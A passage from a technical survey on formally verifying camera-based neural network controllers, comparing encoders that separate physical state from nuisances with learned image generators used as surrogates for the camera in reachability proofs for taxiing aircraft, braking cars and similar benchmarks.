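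Even the statistical independence these methods aim for is less complete than it looks. The encoder outputs a distribution, but engineers normally use its mean as the code. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger regularisation made the coordinates of codes sampled from this distribution less correlated, but generally made the coordinates of the means more correlated. Only the method that directly penalises correlation between the means consistently avoided this.

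### Labels and intervals

The most direct remedy is to label every training image with its true distance and train the encoder to minimise the squared difference between the state block and the label. Only one rotation fits the labels, and the state block is in metres. This requires measured distances and images that contain enough information to determine them.

Sensors such as GPS and radar often give a range of plausible values instead of an exact one. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, train encoders on such ranges. Each image comes with a set of sampled values, and the true value lies in an interval centred on the mean of the distribution they come from. The width of the interval is a fraction δ of the quantity's full range. One version of the method minimises

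reconstruction error + λ‖z_s − m‖² + β · KL(q(z_n|o) ‖ N(0, I)),

where z_s is the state block, z_n the nuisance block and m the average of the sampled values. The reconstruction error makes the two blocks together describe the image. The middle term ties the state block to physical quantities, and the last one limits how much the nuisance block can hold. No term directly penalises a state block that changes with the light. The labels discourage this only if the training images show similar states in different light.

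Mao and colleagues made their intervals from the simulators' true states. They shifted each interval's centre by a random amount, up to half the interval's width in either direction, and drew 50 samples around the shifted centre. These shifts average to zero, so training can average them out with enough images. A real sensor's errors may not average to zero. On the braking benchmark, which has a 60 m range, δ = 10% gives an interval 6 m wide. A radar that always overestimates the distance by 2 m still satisfies the interval assumption, because the true distance is inside the interval. But the encoder would learn the same 2 m overestimate, which is too much for the braking car.

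When labels are coarse, Peper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on jerky readings:

sum over t of ‖p_t − 2p_{t+1} + p_{t+2}‖²,

where p_t is the position read at step t. The term in the sum is zero when the position changes by the same amount at each step. Full braking on the benchmark adds only about 0.0004 m² per step, whereas a single reading that jumps by 1 m and returns adds 6 m². The penalty therefore suppresses flicker and hardly affects real braking. But it does nothing about a constant offset, like the one at dusk in the previous section.

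### Pairs of images

A simulator can draw the same state twice, once in sunshine and once in rain. Training can then penalise any difference between the two state blocks. Peper and colleagues treat this as a special case of equivariance, in which a known change to the image should produce a known change in the code:

loss = average of ‖E(edit(o)) − shift(E(o))‖².

If the edit only dims the image, the state block should not change, which gives the invariance loss. If the edit moves the obstacle 5 m closer, the distance in the code should fall by 5 m. Such edits also rule out an encoder with a constant output, which would have a squared error of 25 m² whenever the obstacle moves by 5 m.

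In principle, pairs can be enough to separate the blocks. Suppose training makes the state block identical for any two images of the same state, and the nuisance block identical for any two images with the same nuisance. Then the state block depends only on the state, and the nuisance block only on the nuisance. Suppose also that the decoder reconstructs every image perfectly. Two states that look different under the same nuisance must then have different state blocks, because otherwise the decoder would produce the same image for both. So the state block contains everything visible about the state and nothing about the nuisance. Its units are still unknown, since it might hold the logarithm of the distance, but edits of known size or a few labels would determine them.

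This argument requires pairs for every state and every nuisance, and perfect agreement within each pair. Real training uses a finite set of pairs and leaves small differences within them. The pairs cover only the nuisances somebody thought to vary. Pairs are hard to obtain outside a simulator, because nobody can film the same instant in sun and in rain, and digitally dimming a photograph does not reproduce dusk exactly.

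### Experiments with physically interpretable world models

Mao et al. and Peper et al. tested some of these losses in world models that predict future observations. In both projects, part of the code represents physical quantities such as position and angle. Mao et al. also build the form of the equations of motion into the model, which learns unknown constants such as a mass or a length.

Mao and colleagues simulated a cart-pole, a lunar lander and a small racing car called Donkey Car, and collected 60,000 runs of at least 50 steps for each. They compared two encoder designs. In the one-stage design, a single network produces both blocks. In the two-stage design, an ordinary autoencoder turns the image into a code, and a second network extracts the physical quantities from that code. Each design had a continuous version and a discrete one, which replaces the code with the nearest of 512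 stored vectors.

They report that their models predicted the state up to 30 steps ahead more accurately than the alternatives they tried, and that the learned constants for the cart-pole and the lander came close to the true values. They also ran the original controller on images rebuilt from the code and compared its actions with the correct ones. In the table, the first number in each cell is for exact labels and the second for δ = 10%.

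| System and measure | One-stage, continuous | One-stage, discrete | Two-stage, continuous | Two-stage, discrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, correct actions (%) | 98.0 → 94.0 | 95.0 → 87.2 | 95.5 → 88.0 | 97.2 → 92.5 |
| Lunar lander, correct actions (%) | 93.0 → 87.1 | 85.5 → 78.3 | 86.2 → 80.0 | 91.5 → 84.5 |
| Donkey Car, error in action | 0.12 → 0.15 | 0.21 → 0.32 | 0.15 → 0.22 | 0.15 → 0.19 |

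Mao and colleagues recommend the two-stage discrete design, which estimated the state from single images most accurately. In this table, though, the one-stage continuous design has the best average in every row, often by less than the reported spread. Even the best design led to a wrong action in about one frame in eight on the lunar lander with δ = 10%. That is a lot for a system that acts many times a second, although Mao and colleagues describe the controller's actions as largely unperturbed.

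The experiments show that an encoder can learn physical quantities from rough labels. They do not test whether it ignores nuisances, because Mao and colleagues leave changes in visual conditions to future work.

Peper and colleagues worked with the cart-pole and the lunar lander. Their baseline combined a variational autoencoder, whose code had 64 numbers, a few of them trained to match physical quantities, with a recurrent network that predicted the next code. Using a separate encoder for the physical quantities reduced the prediction error, especially over longer horizons. Estimating velocities from successive positions and using them as additional labels also reduced the error. Equivariance training helped on the lander but had less effect on the cart-pole. The edits in that test moved or rotated objects but did not change brightness, which is the example Peper and colleagues use to explain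 the idea.

They also split the image decoder into three smaller decoders, each drawing one part of the picture, because smaller networks are easier to verify. This removed 28% of the parameters on the cart-pole and 78% on the lander. The average squared error rose from 0.029 to 0.052 on the cart-pole and from 0.188 to 0.306 on the lander. These errors are not fully comparable, because the smaller decoders received the exact physical state while the baseline received a learned code.

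### Actions

Most robots already log their own actions, and these contain information about the state. Steering moves the car but not the clouds. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, use this to separate the two without labels or rewards. They assume that the world consists of a part s that responds to the actions and an exogenous part e that never interacts with it:

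next s = T(s, action),  next e depends only on e and chance.

They also assume that s has finitely many values, that each image comes from exactly one pair (s, e), and that the agent can get from any s to any other in at most D steps.

AC-State encodes two images taken k steps apart. A classifier then predicts the first action taken between them from the two codes and k. Of all the encoders that allow the best possible prediction, the method selects the one with the fewest distinct codes. In driving, for example, clouds don't help predict the steering, so the smallest code omits them. This works only if the agent chose its actions without regard to the exogenous part. If the driver slowed whenever it rained, rain would help predict the braking, and the code would keep it.

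A long corridor shows why one step is not enough. An agent moves one place left or right at each step, and the encoder outputs only the remainder when its position is divided by 3. Moving right raises the remainder by 1 and moving left lowers it by 1 (counting 0 as following 2), so the classifier predicts every single-step action correctly, even though places 1 and 100 have the same code. Over three steps, the classifier can't distinguish three moves right from three moves left, because both leave the remainder unchanged.

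Lamb and colleagues claimed that checking up to D steps was always sufficient. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) gives counterexamples. In one, four states form a two-step loop and a three-step loop that share one state, where the agent chooses which loop to take. Any state can be reached from any other in at most three steps, so D = 3. But two of the states can't both be reached from the same starting state in the same number of steps unless that number is at least four. With k up to 3, training never requires AC-State to distinguish these two states, so it merges them.

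Levine and colleagues proved that 2D² + D steps are enough whenever such a common starting point exists, which is 21 steps in this example. They also constructed systems for which roughly D²/2 steps are not enough, so the number of steps needed in the worst case grows quadratically with D. In periodic systems, where the agent can return to a state only after a multiple of some number of steps greater than one, two states may have no common starting point. AC-State can then fail however many steps it uses.

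They add a second loss, for a model that predicts the next code from the current code and the action. In another of their examples, AC-State reduced five true states to three codes, and the current code and action no longer determined the next code. The added loss penalises this. A verifier that follows codes from step to step also needs the current code and action to determine the next one. Any encoder that minimises the sum of the two losses with the fewest codes recovers the true part s and how it moves. The proof assumes a finite number of states and unlimited data, but a car's distance and speed are continuous, and the theorem gives no error bound for an encoder trained on a finite log.

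*Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* (Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet, 2022) keeps both the controllable and uncontrollable parts of the world, in separate blocks of each image's code. One network predicts the next controllable block from the whole code and the action. Another predicts the next uncontrollable block from its current value, without the action. Both predictions would be perfect if every image had the same code, so a further loss pushes the codes of different images apart. A last network learns to predict the uncontrollable block from the controllable one, while training adjusts the encoder to make that prediction fail.

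An encoder trained on 48×48-pixel images of four mazes learned to represent the agent's position with two numbers and the layout of the walls with a third. The agent cannot move the walls, but it needs to know their layout to plan a route.

### Rewards

A reward signal allows a different criterion: keep whatever affects the reward, now or later. Bisimulation makes this precise. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are again bisimilar. A bisimulation metric measures how far two states are from this ideal:

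d(s, s′) = max over actions of ( |r − r′| + c · W ).

r and r′ are the rewards in the two states, and c is a discount factor between 0 and 1. W is the distance between the two distributions of next states, measured with d. If the dynamics are deterministic, W is the distance d between the two next states. Training adjusts the encoder on pairs of recorded steps until the distance between two codes roughly equals |r − r′| plus c times the distance between the next codes.

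Two images of the same car in different light have the same rewards and the same future, so the distance d between them is zero and they should receive the same code. Peper and colleagues mention earlier work that used such metrics to make the code for an obstacle insensitive to its type, size and brightness. If the reward is −1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, any two states less than 1 apart are both safe or both unsafe. This property is useful in a proof, and researchers have applied model checking to latent models trained this way.

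The resulting code is not in metres, however. If the car travels at a constant 15 m/s without braking, it crashes after 20 steps from 15 m and after 40 steps from 30 m. With c = 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for a crash, which ends the run, the metric puts these two states about 0.14 apart. The states at 45 m and 60 m are also 15 m apart, but the metric puts them only about 0.002 apart because both crashes are far in the future. A small error in the network could hide that difference.

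A designer can also combine rewards with actions, as Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (2023), do. Their method, IFactor, sorts everything in the scene into four blocks according to whether actions affect it directly and whether it affects the reward, now or later. Their example is driving:

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
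| Actions affect it directly | the car's speed, position and direction | music, air conditioning |
| Actions do not affect it directly | surrounding vehicles, weather | distant scenery |

Liu and colleagues proved that images, actions and rewards together determine each block up to a one-to-one function. The controller can then read the two blocks that affect the reward and ignore the others. The proof assumes that images and rewards together determine all the hidden variables through a smooth, invertible map, and that this map varies enough from state to state, which rules out linear maps. It also assumes that one variable influences another only after at least one time step. The result does not separate speed from position within a block or give either of them units.

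On synthetic data that satisfied these assumptions, the learned blocks explained 97% to 100% of the variance in the matching true blocks and up to 25% of the variance in non-matching ones. Some of that 25% may reflect real dependence, since the method allows the true blocks to influence each other.

### Tests with visual distractors

Liu and colleagues also tested IFactor on images with deliberate distractions. One test added a second cart-pole that the agent could not control and a green light that it could control but that did not affect the reward. IFactor assigned both distractors to the expected blocks, but it put the real cart's position in the controllable block and its pole's angle in the uncontrollable one. This happened because the force acts on the cart at once but reaches the pole one step later, and IFactor treats a variable as controllable only if the action affects it immediately.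 A designer who kept only the controllable block would lose the angle, which the controller needs to keep the pole upright.

Another test used RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk, with flickering lights, a shaking camera and a moving video in the background. The arm had to press a button that turns a screen green. IFactor performed about as well as the best earlier method, Denoised MDP, and better than the other methods. Controllers did best when they read only the two reward-relevant blocks. Removing the uncontrollable block or adding the irrelevant ones made them worse.

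IFactor classified the colour of the screen as irrelevant to the reward, even though the goal was to turn the screen green. Liu and colleagues explain that once the code represents the arm pressing the button, the colour adds nothing to the prediction of the reward. Omitting the colour is fine for control, but if the property to prove is "the screen turns green", the verifier has to infer the colour from the position of the arm, because the blocks that the controller reads do not contain it.

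IFactor earned higher rewards than the alternatives in most settings on three movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies with joints. The distractions included background video, sensor noise and camera jitter. Each result is an average over three training runs.

### A pedestrian

Suppose a car is driving along a street where a pedestrian may step off the kerb. The driver cannot control the pedestrian, but the car's safety depends on where the pedestrian is, so the pedestrian's position is part of the physical state rather than a nuisance.

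An encoder that separates state by controllability is likely to discard a pedestrian. Lamb and colleagues count an obstacle that blocks a robot arm as part of the controllable world, because it changes how the arm moves. But a pedestrian changes how the car moves only in a collision, and a recorded log should not contain any. In such a log, the pedestrian and the car move independently of each other, as the definition of the exogenous part requires. Lamb and colleagues give the example of cars on the far side of a divided freeway, which a good encoder should ignore. Nothing in a log of actions without collisions would lead AC-State to treat the pedestrian differently from those cars.

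The proof then fails in one of two ways. If the verifier treats the pedestrian as a nuisance, the low-dimensional loop leaves the pedestrian out, so the proof applies only to a street without pedestrians. If the verifier instead treats the pedestrian as part of the state, each code represents the car at some place on the road with the pedestrian anywhere, including directly in front of the car. Every code for a place where a pedestrian could stand is then unsafe, so the verifier can't prove the controller safe.

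Kooi and colleagues keep the uncontrollable block, which preserves information about the pedestrian but may also include the daylight, because both change independently of the car's actions. If the controller reads that block, the light can affect braking again. The split is also not always clean, because the car's actions can affect where the pedestrian goes. For example, a pedestrian who sees the car coming may step back.

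Reward is a better criterion for separating state from nuisance. IFactor's reward-relevant but uncontrollable block is meant for things like surrounding vehicles, and a pedestrian belongs there if the reward penalizes collisions. But if the reward measures only progress and lane position, and the log contains no collisions, nothing in the reward distinguishes the pedestrian from distant scenery. A bisimulation metric has the same weakness, since it compares states only by their rewards and the transitions that lead to rewards.

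Even a reward that penalizes collisions may have little effect on training. Suppose a collision lowers the reward by 1 and occurs in one of every 100,000 frames. A model that never predicts a collision then has an average squared error in the reward of only 0.00001. Representing the pedestrian can therefore reduce the training error very little, unless the designer adds many more collisions or near misses to the data, which in practice means simulating them.

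Labels avoid these problems if the designer thinks to label the distance to the nearest pedestrian, but the designer must also think of cyclists, dogs and fallen branches.

### Why a good average score is not a bound

Researchers usually judge separation by a score computed over a whole data set. Locatello and colleagues compared six such scores. One is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts, from the codes, which factor was held fixed in a batch of images. Another, the mutual information gap, takes the two coordinates that carry the most information about a factor and measures how much more the first carries than the second. A longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), found that codes rated as disentangled by one score are not always rated so by another.

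A proof needs an error bound in metres, and these scores do not provide one. The mutual information gap, for example, does not in principle change when a one-to-one function scrambles a coordinate, so a code that reported 10 m as 50 and 50 m as 10 could still score perfectly.

An accuracy measure such as the share of variance explained comes closer, but a high score can still correspond to a large error. IFactor reached about 98% on synthetic data. For distances spread evenly between 0 and 60 m, that corresponds to a typical error of 2.4 m, more than twice the braking car's 1.06 m. The encoder would have to explain 99.6% of the variance to bring even the typical error down to 1.06 m.

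The worst error can be much larger than the typical one. Suppose an encoder is exact except in low sun, which affects one frame in 1,000 and makes it overestimate the distance by 5 m. The encoder still explains 99.99% of the variance. But the affected frames occur in runs, because a car that turns towards the sun faces it for several seconds. If this happens on the approach to the obstacle, the car needs 14.19 m to stop but is only 11 m away when the estimate falls to 16 m.

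## Image generators with unlabelled noise inputs

Even with a well-trained encoder, a proof needs some description of the images the camera could produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a learned image generator during verification and left the controller unchanged. Cai and colleagues later adopted this approach and called it surrogate verification.

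### The surrogate method

The generator g produces an image from a state s and a noise vector η. The state determines where the runway markings or the obstacle appear. The noise, a short vector of random numbers, accounts for whatever else varied between the training images. Engineers train g as a conditional GAN on recorded pairs of states and images, with no labels specifying what the noise should represent.

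Feeding the generated image into the controller C gives a single joined network:

u = C(g(s, η)).

Its inputs are the state and the noise, which together are only a handful of numbers. A verifier can therefore treat it as a controller that reads the state, with η as an extra input that may take any value in a chosen box B. The resulting theorem has this form:

for every starting state in I and every sequence η₀, η₁, … of noise vectors in B, the loop  next s = f(s, C(g(s, η)))  never enters the unsafe set A.

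The real camera appears nowhere in this statement. To carry the result over to the real system, the generator must also cover the camera:

for every state s the loop can reach and every allowed nuisance ξ, some η in B gives C(g(s, η)) = C(cam(s, ξ)).

Every run of the real loop is then a run of the surrogate loop, because at each step some noise vector produces the same command. None of the work described below proves this condition, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. A failure in the surrogate loop does not prove that the real loop can fail, because the failure may depend on an image that no camera would record.

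### An aircraft on a runway

Katz and colleagues tested the method on a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan that taxis down a runway at 5 m/s in the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with a camera on its right wing. The state is the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ. A network estimates both from the image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle φ. With p in metres and a time step of Δt seconds, the loop is

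φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,  next p = p + 5Δt sin θ,  next θ = θ + Δt tan φ

The steering rule uses degrees and the update of θ uses radians. The two properties to prove are that the aircraft stays on the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centreline, and that the controller brings it close to the centre.

The training set contained 10,000 images from a single 200 m stretch of the runway, with positions up to 11 m from the centreline and heading errors up to 30°. Preprocessing reduced each image to 8×16 grey pixels and shifted its brightness so that the average pixel value was 0.5. The generator had two noise inputs, each between −1 and 1. Katz and colleagues meant them to capture the aircraft's position along the runway, which affects how much of a centreline dash is visible.

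Convolutional GANs produce realistic images, but most verification tools require fully connected networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a convolutional GAN and then distilled it, training a smaller network with four hidden layers of 256 units to imitate its images. The smaller network's loss was the pixel difference from the original generator's images, minus a small bonus for images that the GAN's second network, the discriminator, classified as real. They also tried training the small network directly against the discriminator, but that version seemed to produce only views of the runway between two dashes, a common GAN failure called mode collapse. A proof based on it would not have covered frames with a dash in view.

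For the proof, Katz and colleagues divided the state space into a 128×128 grid with cells of about 17 cm by 0.47°. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all noise vectors. Combining these angles with the edges of the cell gives a box of possible next states, and every cell that overlaps this box counts as reachable. In early results, noise near the limits of its range often produced images with artefacts, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the possible noise vectors.

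They checked the first property by working backwards from the runway's edges. A cell is unresolved if it lies off the runway or if an unresolved cell is reachable from it, and every other cell is safe. The safe cells cover every position on the runway when the heading error is reasonably small. In the unresolved cells on the runway, the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, and it is probably too late to turn back.

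For the second property, they computed the reachable set forwards from all positions on the runway with heading errors of up to 10°. The set shrank towards the centreline and stopped changing after 16 seconds. Once the reachable cells are the same at two successive steps, they stay the same at every later step, so the aircraft in the surrogate loop stays near the centreline indefinitely.

### How well the generator covers real images

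Katz and colleagues also measured how close the generator comes to the training images. For an image o recorded in state s, they computed

min over η of ‖g(s, η) − o‖,

using a verification tool that finds the true minimum. Their recall measure is the share of training images for which this distance is at most r, plotted for different values of r. The distilled generator had better recall than the one with mode collapse. Its worst match, near the limit of the state range, showed the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

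A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel changed from white to black, or that all 128 pixels are off by 0.09. The controller may respond quite differently to these two changes, and recall does not measure its response. Recall is also a share of the training images, so it cannot rule out a bad match on other images. The controller's behaviour is more direct evidence. Its estimates of position and heading had similar errors on real and generated images, and simulated paths from nine starting positions looked alike for the two kinds of image. These tests still cover only a sample of cases, all from the same runway.

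### Joining the dynamics and chaining steps

This procedure produces both kinds of surplus that Cai and colleagues identified. It causes one-step error by combining the largest steering angle in a cell with the largest heading error, even if no single state has both. It then causes multi-step error by rounding the result up to whole cells at every step.

To reduce one-step error, Cai and colleagues first added the dynamics to the joined network as a final layer and ran α,β-CROWN on the whole network. This failed on the taxiing task because the tool's initial rough bounds allowed steering angles beyond 90°, where the tangent is unbounded. They then switched to nnenum, whose star sets track which states lead to which steering angles, and replaced the dynamics with a linear approximation plus a bound on its error. In one example, this left 13 cells reachable from a single cell in one step, down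 from 18.

To reduce multi-step error, Cai and colleagues chained two steps before rounding. Each step has its own noise vector, so the chained network has six inputs instead of four. The verifier must also compute the states after the first step, or it could miss a brief excursion off the runway. The table compares the results with those of the original method, which they reran as a baseline.

| | Baseline | Joined dynamics, one step | Joined dynamics, two steps |
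|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final reachable set | 661 | 383 | 240 |
| Seconds until the set stops changing | 22 | 22 | 26 |

Chaining and joining together make the two-step method's final set 64% smaller than the baseline's. The extra precision matters most when the task leaves less margin for error. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained controller, the baseline failed and both of the newer methods succeeded. However, the two-step analysis took 3,955 hours of computing, compared with 51 for the one-step analysis.

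On the emergency-braking benchmark, with grey images at 20 a second, chaining three steps verified about a quarter of the cells. Cai and colleagues also tried a version with colour images, which have 24 times as many pixel values as the taxiing images. Its generator and controller together contain 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers of the kind used in transformers. At 10 images a second, three chained steps verified 5,707 cells, simulation falsified 3,517, and 7.8% remained unresolved. This took about 3,600 hours, or five months on a single machine.

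### Sampling the starting states

Much of this cost comes from covering every starting state. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, check only a random sample of starting states but still require each proof to hold for all noise vectors. They begin with an assumption about the generator:

‖cam(s, ξ) − g(s, η)‖ ≤ ε  for every s and ξ, with some η that may depend on both.

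At every step, the verifier can allow any image within ε of a generated one. If the real image is always within ε of a generated one, it is always among those allowed, so the computed reachable set contains the real reachable set. This gives the coverage that the surrogate method needs.

Now draw N starting states independently from the distribution of starts in actual use, and let V be the number from which the verifier proves the system safe for K steps. With a confidence of at least 1 − δ,

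probability of a safe start ≥ V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ).

Ma and colleagues use N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, so the square root is 0.030. Even if the verifier proves all 2,000 starts safe, the formula guarantees only 97.0%. Reducing the deduction to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million samples. However, the formula is loose when every sampled start passes, and an exact calculation gives 0.05 to the power 1/2,000, or 99.85%, at the same confidence. Both figures apply only while the system keeps starting from the same distribution of states.

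Ma and colleagues also train controllers to be easier to verify. They start from a controller that already performs well and add a penalty based on the verifier's bounds, so loose bounds increase the loss even if the controller is safe. They train more often on starting states that are hard to verify and gradually increase the number of steps K.

They tested this on aircraft taxiing in X-Plane, lane following in CARLA, a 1:10 scale car in a physical miniature city, and a simulated drone. The generators had ten noise inputs and produced greyscale images of 8×16 pixels, or 64×64 for the drone. The guaranteed probability of safety was significantly higher than for controllers trained with three existing safe-training methods. The drone's task was to avoid an obstacle, but the safety properties listed for the proof are that it stays between 0.2 and 15 m above the ground and does not roll or pitch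 by more than 1.2 radians (69°).

The assumption about ε is the weak point. To test it, Ma and colleagues searched for the noise vector that best reproduced each image in a test set. The average squared error fell rapidly as they increased the number of noise inputs from 2 to 64. But the theorem depends on the largest error over all states and nuisances, which an average over test images does not bound.

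A large ε also brings back the problem with tolerance boxes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 in every pixel of a 64×64 image amounts to a distance of 6.4. An ε of 6.4 would also allow images in which 40 pixels have switched from black to white, enough to add or erase a small object.

### Checking commands without closing the loop

The decoder of a variational autoencoder is also an image generator, with latent codes as its inputs. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) use one in SEVIN, the method they present in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*. They recorded front-camera images and the autopilot's steering commands in CARLA, and trained an autoencoder that compresses each 80×64 greyscale image to eight numbers.

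For each range of steering commands, SEVIN collects the codes of the matching images, drops those more than two standard deviations from their mean, and forms the convex hull of the rest, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. It can also add a small margin. α,β-CROWN then checks that

for every code z in the region, C(decoder(z)) lies in the range of commands.

Parameshwaran and Wang checked five such specifications for each of two controllers, NvidiaNet and ResNet18. Two required only the correct sign of the steering command, and three required narrower ranges, such as 0.1 to 0.4. Both controllers passed all five on clean images, and each check took less than a second. Two of the specifications took 3 to 5 seconds each to check directly on pixels.

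They then retrained the autoencoder on a mixture of clean and altered images. ResNet18 passed all five checks when the altered images had between 60% and 140% of the original brightness, but failed two when the range was 50% to 150%. NvidiaNet failed one even at 80% to 120%. With motion blur, ResNet18 passed all five checks. NvidiaNet was tested at two blur levels and failed one check at the stronger level.

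It is unclear which images these regions represent. The code of a straight road may lie halfway between the codes of two right-hand bends, and a perfect controller would then fail the check. Parameshwaran and Wang argue that every code in the region matches the range of commands, but this assumes that a mixture of codes corresponds to a similar mixture of commands, which a nonlinear decoder does not guarantee. Dropping distant codes also excludes unusual images. If the codes followed an eight-dimensional Gaussian with equal spread in all directions, only about 14% would lie within two standard deviations of the centre.

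SEVIN also does not verify the car's trajectory. If a bend requires a steering value of 0.35 and the controller outputs 0.1, the controller still satisfies the specification, which allows any value from 0.1 to 0.4, but the car may leave the road. To check whether it does, a verifier would have to compute the car's next position and the next image, and SEVIN models neither. Parameshwaran and Wang leave this closed-loop analysis to future work.

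### What a range of noise values means

In all these methods, the width of the noise range or latent region is part of the theorem, but it corresponds to no known range of lighting or weather. Suppose the training images differ only in brightness b, spread evenly between −1 (dusk) and 1 (noon), and the generator has one noise input η, also spread evenly between −1 and 1. Brightness could depend on the noise in any of these ways:

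b = η,  b = 2|η| − 1,  b = 1 − 2|η|.

All three generators produce every brightness equally often, so GAN training cannot distinguish them. Katz and colleagues reduced the range of η to ±0.8. With that range, the first generator loses the darkest 10% and the brightest 10% of the images, the second loses the brightest 20%, and the third loses the darkest 20%. If the controller fails only in the darkest 10%, a verifier could prove it safe with the first or third generator, but with the second it would be unsafe. The theorem would specify the same range of η in each case.

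The noise also cannot represent anything absent from the training images. In the taxiing task, preprocessing removes differences in overall brightness, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather conditions and times of day to future work. Ma and colleagues intend their ten noise inputs to capture factors such as lighting and road texture, but the training does not assign either factor to a particular input or range.

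On the braking benchmark, Cai and colleagues limit each of the four noise inputs to ±0.01, although they describe the generator's noise as standard Gaussian. Only about four in a billion noise vectors drawn from that distribution fall within these limits. The proof therefore covers little more than one image per distance, unless the generator is extremely sensitive to its noise. Wider limits would make verification harder, and because the inputs are unlabelled, nobody could say how much more rain or darkness the proof then covered.

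SEVIN comes closer to verifying a named condition, because Parameshwaran and Wang choose the brightness range of the altered training images. But they build the verified region from the codes of sampled images, so it isn't guaranteed to include every road scene at, say, 85% brightness.

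## Image generators driven by the state and named physical conditions

GAN training doesn't tie the noise input to anything physical, so a proof over a range of noise values is hard to interpret. One group has removed the noise input, so that the state alone determines the image. Another has replaced the noise input with a measurable quantity, the height of the sun. A third has dropped the learned generator and computes the image from the geometry of the scene.

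### One image per state

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Closed-loop Reachability Analysis of End-to-End Vision-based Control*, replace the camera with a network g that takes only the physical state and draws one image. The loop becomes

next s = f(s, C(g(s))),

so the verifier has nothing to bound except the state. *Action-Guided Reachability*, the source of the earlier comparison between intervals, linear bounds and star sets, is the current version of the same paper.

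The training data are 10,000 pairs of states and 96×96 grey images for each system. Engineers can collect them by placing the system in random states, without running the controller. A network that starts from a few numbers cannot reproduce every detail of such an image, and the controller ignores most of the details anyway. Geng and colleagues therefore measure which pixels matter. They cover one small patch of a recorded image at a time with the same patch of a reference image and record how much the controller's command changes. The saliency ψ of a pixel is the average change over all the patches that cover it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each image. Training then minimises

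average over pixels of w · (g(s) − o)² + λ · |C(g(s)) − C(o)|²,  with w = w_low + (w_high − w_low) ψ.

The first term penalises errors more heavily where the controller is sensitive. The second penalises any difference between the controller's commands for the generated and recorded images. A proof about the original camera needs these commands to be equal, but training brings them close only on average and only for controller C.

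### Choosing which side of a box to split

Even with the noise removed, the verifier's boxes of states are too large for tight bounds. In the four-dimensional version of Geng and colleagues' braking system, the starting set includes brake strength and the deceleration with the brakes off, which the camera cannot see. Halving every side at once quickly multiplies the boxes, so halving one side at a time takes less computation, provided the right side is chosen.

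One existing rule splits a box along the side that most affects the current command. It never splits the brake strength, or the velocity of a cart-pole's cart, because the current image does not show them. Another rule splits the side that most affects the property to prove. On the cart-pole, only 6% of its splits were on the cart's velocity, because the property hardly depends on velocity. But the velocity determines where the cart will be in later frames, and therefore what the controller will see. Geng and colleagues' rule, action-guided splitting, uses simulated runs to score each side by how far the controller's actions diverge along it. With this rule, 34% of the splits were on the velocity. A separate statistical model, a Gaussian process, determines which boxes to check first.

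The table gives the percentage of the starting set still unresolved after 400 seconds (800 for the four-dimensional systems). All columns use the same linear bounds.

| System | Uniform splitting | Best other rule | Action-guided splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car (2 dimensions) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Pendulum (2) | 22.7 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Cart-pole (4) | 27.5 | 17.9 | 8.2 |
| Braking (4) | 87.2 | 61.0 | 55.6 |

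With two dimensions, several splitting rules do equally well. The new rule helps most on the cart-pole. On the braking system, it made 53% of its splits on the two quantities the camera cannot see, and more than half of the starting set remained unresolved.

### How much the noise costs

Geng and colleagues also ran the same verifier from the same starting boxes with a conditional GAN in place of their generator. Their generator, which has no noise input, gave reachable tubes (the reachable sets at all time steps) that were 2.0 to 637 times smaller than the GAN's, and bounds on the safety margin that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. Its images had 3.2 to 16.6 times less squared pixel error relative to the originals, and its runs stayed 1.2 to 50 times closer to runs with the original camera.

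The larger factors partly reflect the test conditions. How much a GAN inflates the tubes depends on how far the noise may vary. In an earlier version of the paper, the noise ranged from −0.8 to 0.8, following Katz and colleagues, whereas Cai and colleagues allowed only ±0.01 on their braking benchmark. The paper also defines the camera as a function of the state alone, so a noise input has no real variation to represent and can only add error. The comparison doesn't test whether a noise input would help when the images also vary with nuisance factors.

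### What happened to the guarantee for the original camera

Earlier versions of the paper went further by using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a sample of measured errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. In one version, Geng and colleagues ran the system from random states, once with the original camera and once with the generator, and recorded the largest gap between the two runs. They then enlarged the final reachable set by a gap that a new run would exceed with at most 5% probability.

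| Gap at 95% | Cart-pole | Mountain car | Pendulum | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with noise | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 | 0.012 |
| No noise, pixel loss only | 0.111 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.008 |
| No noise, pixel and command losses | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.007 |

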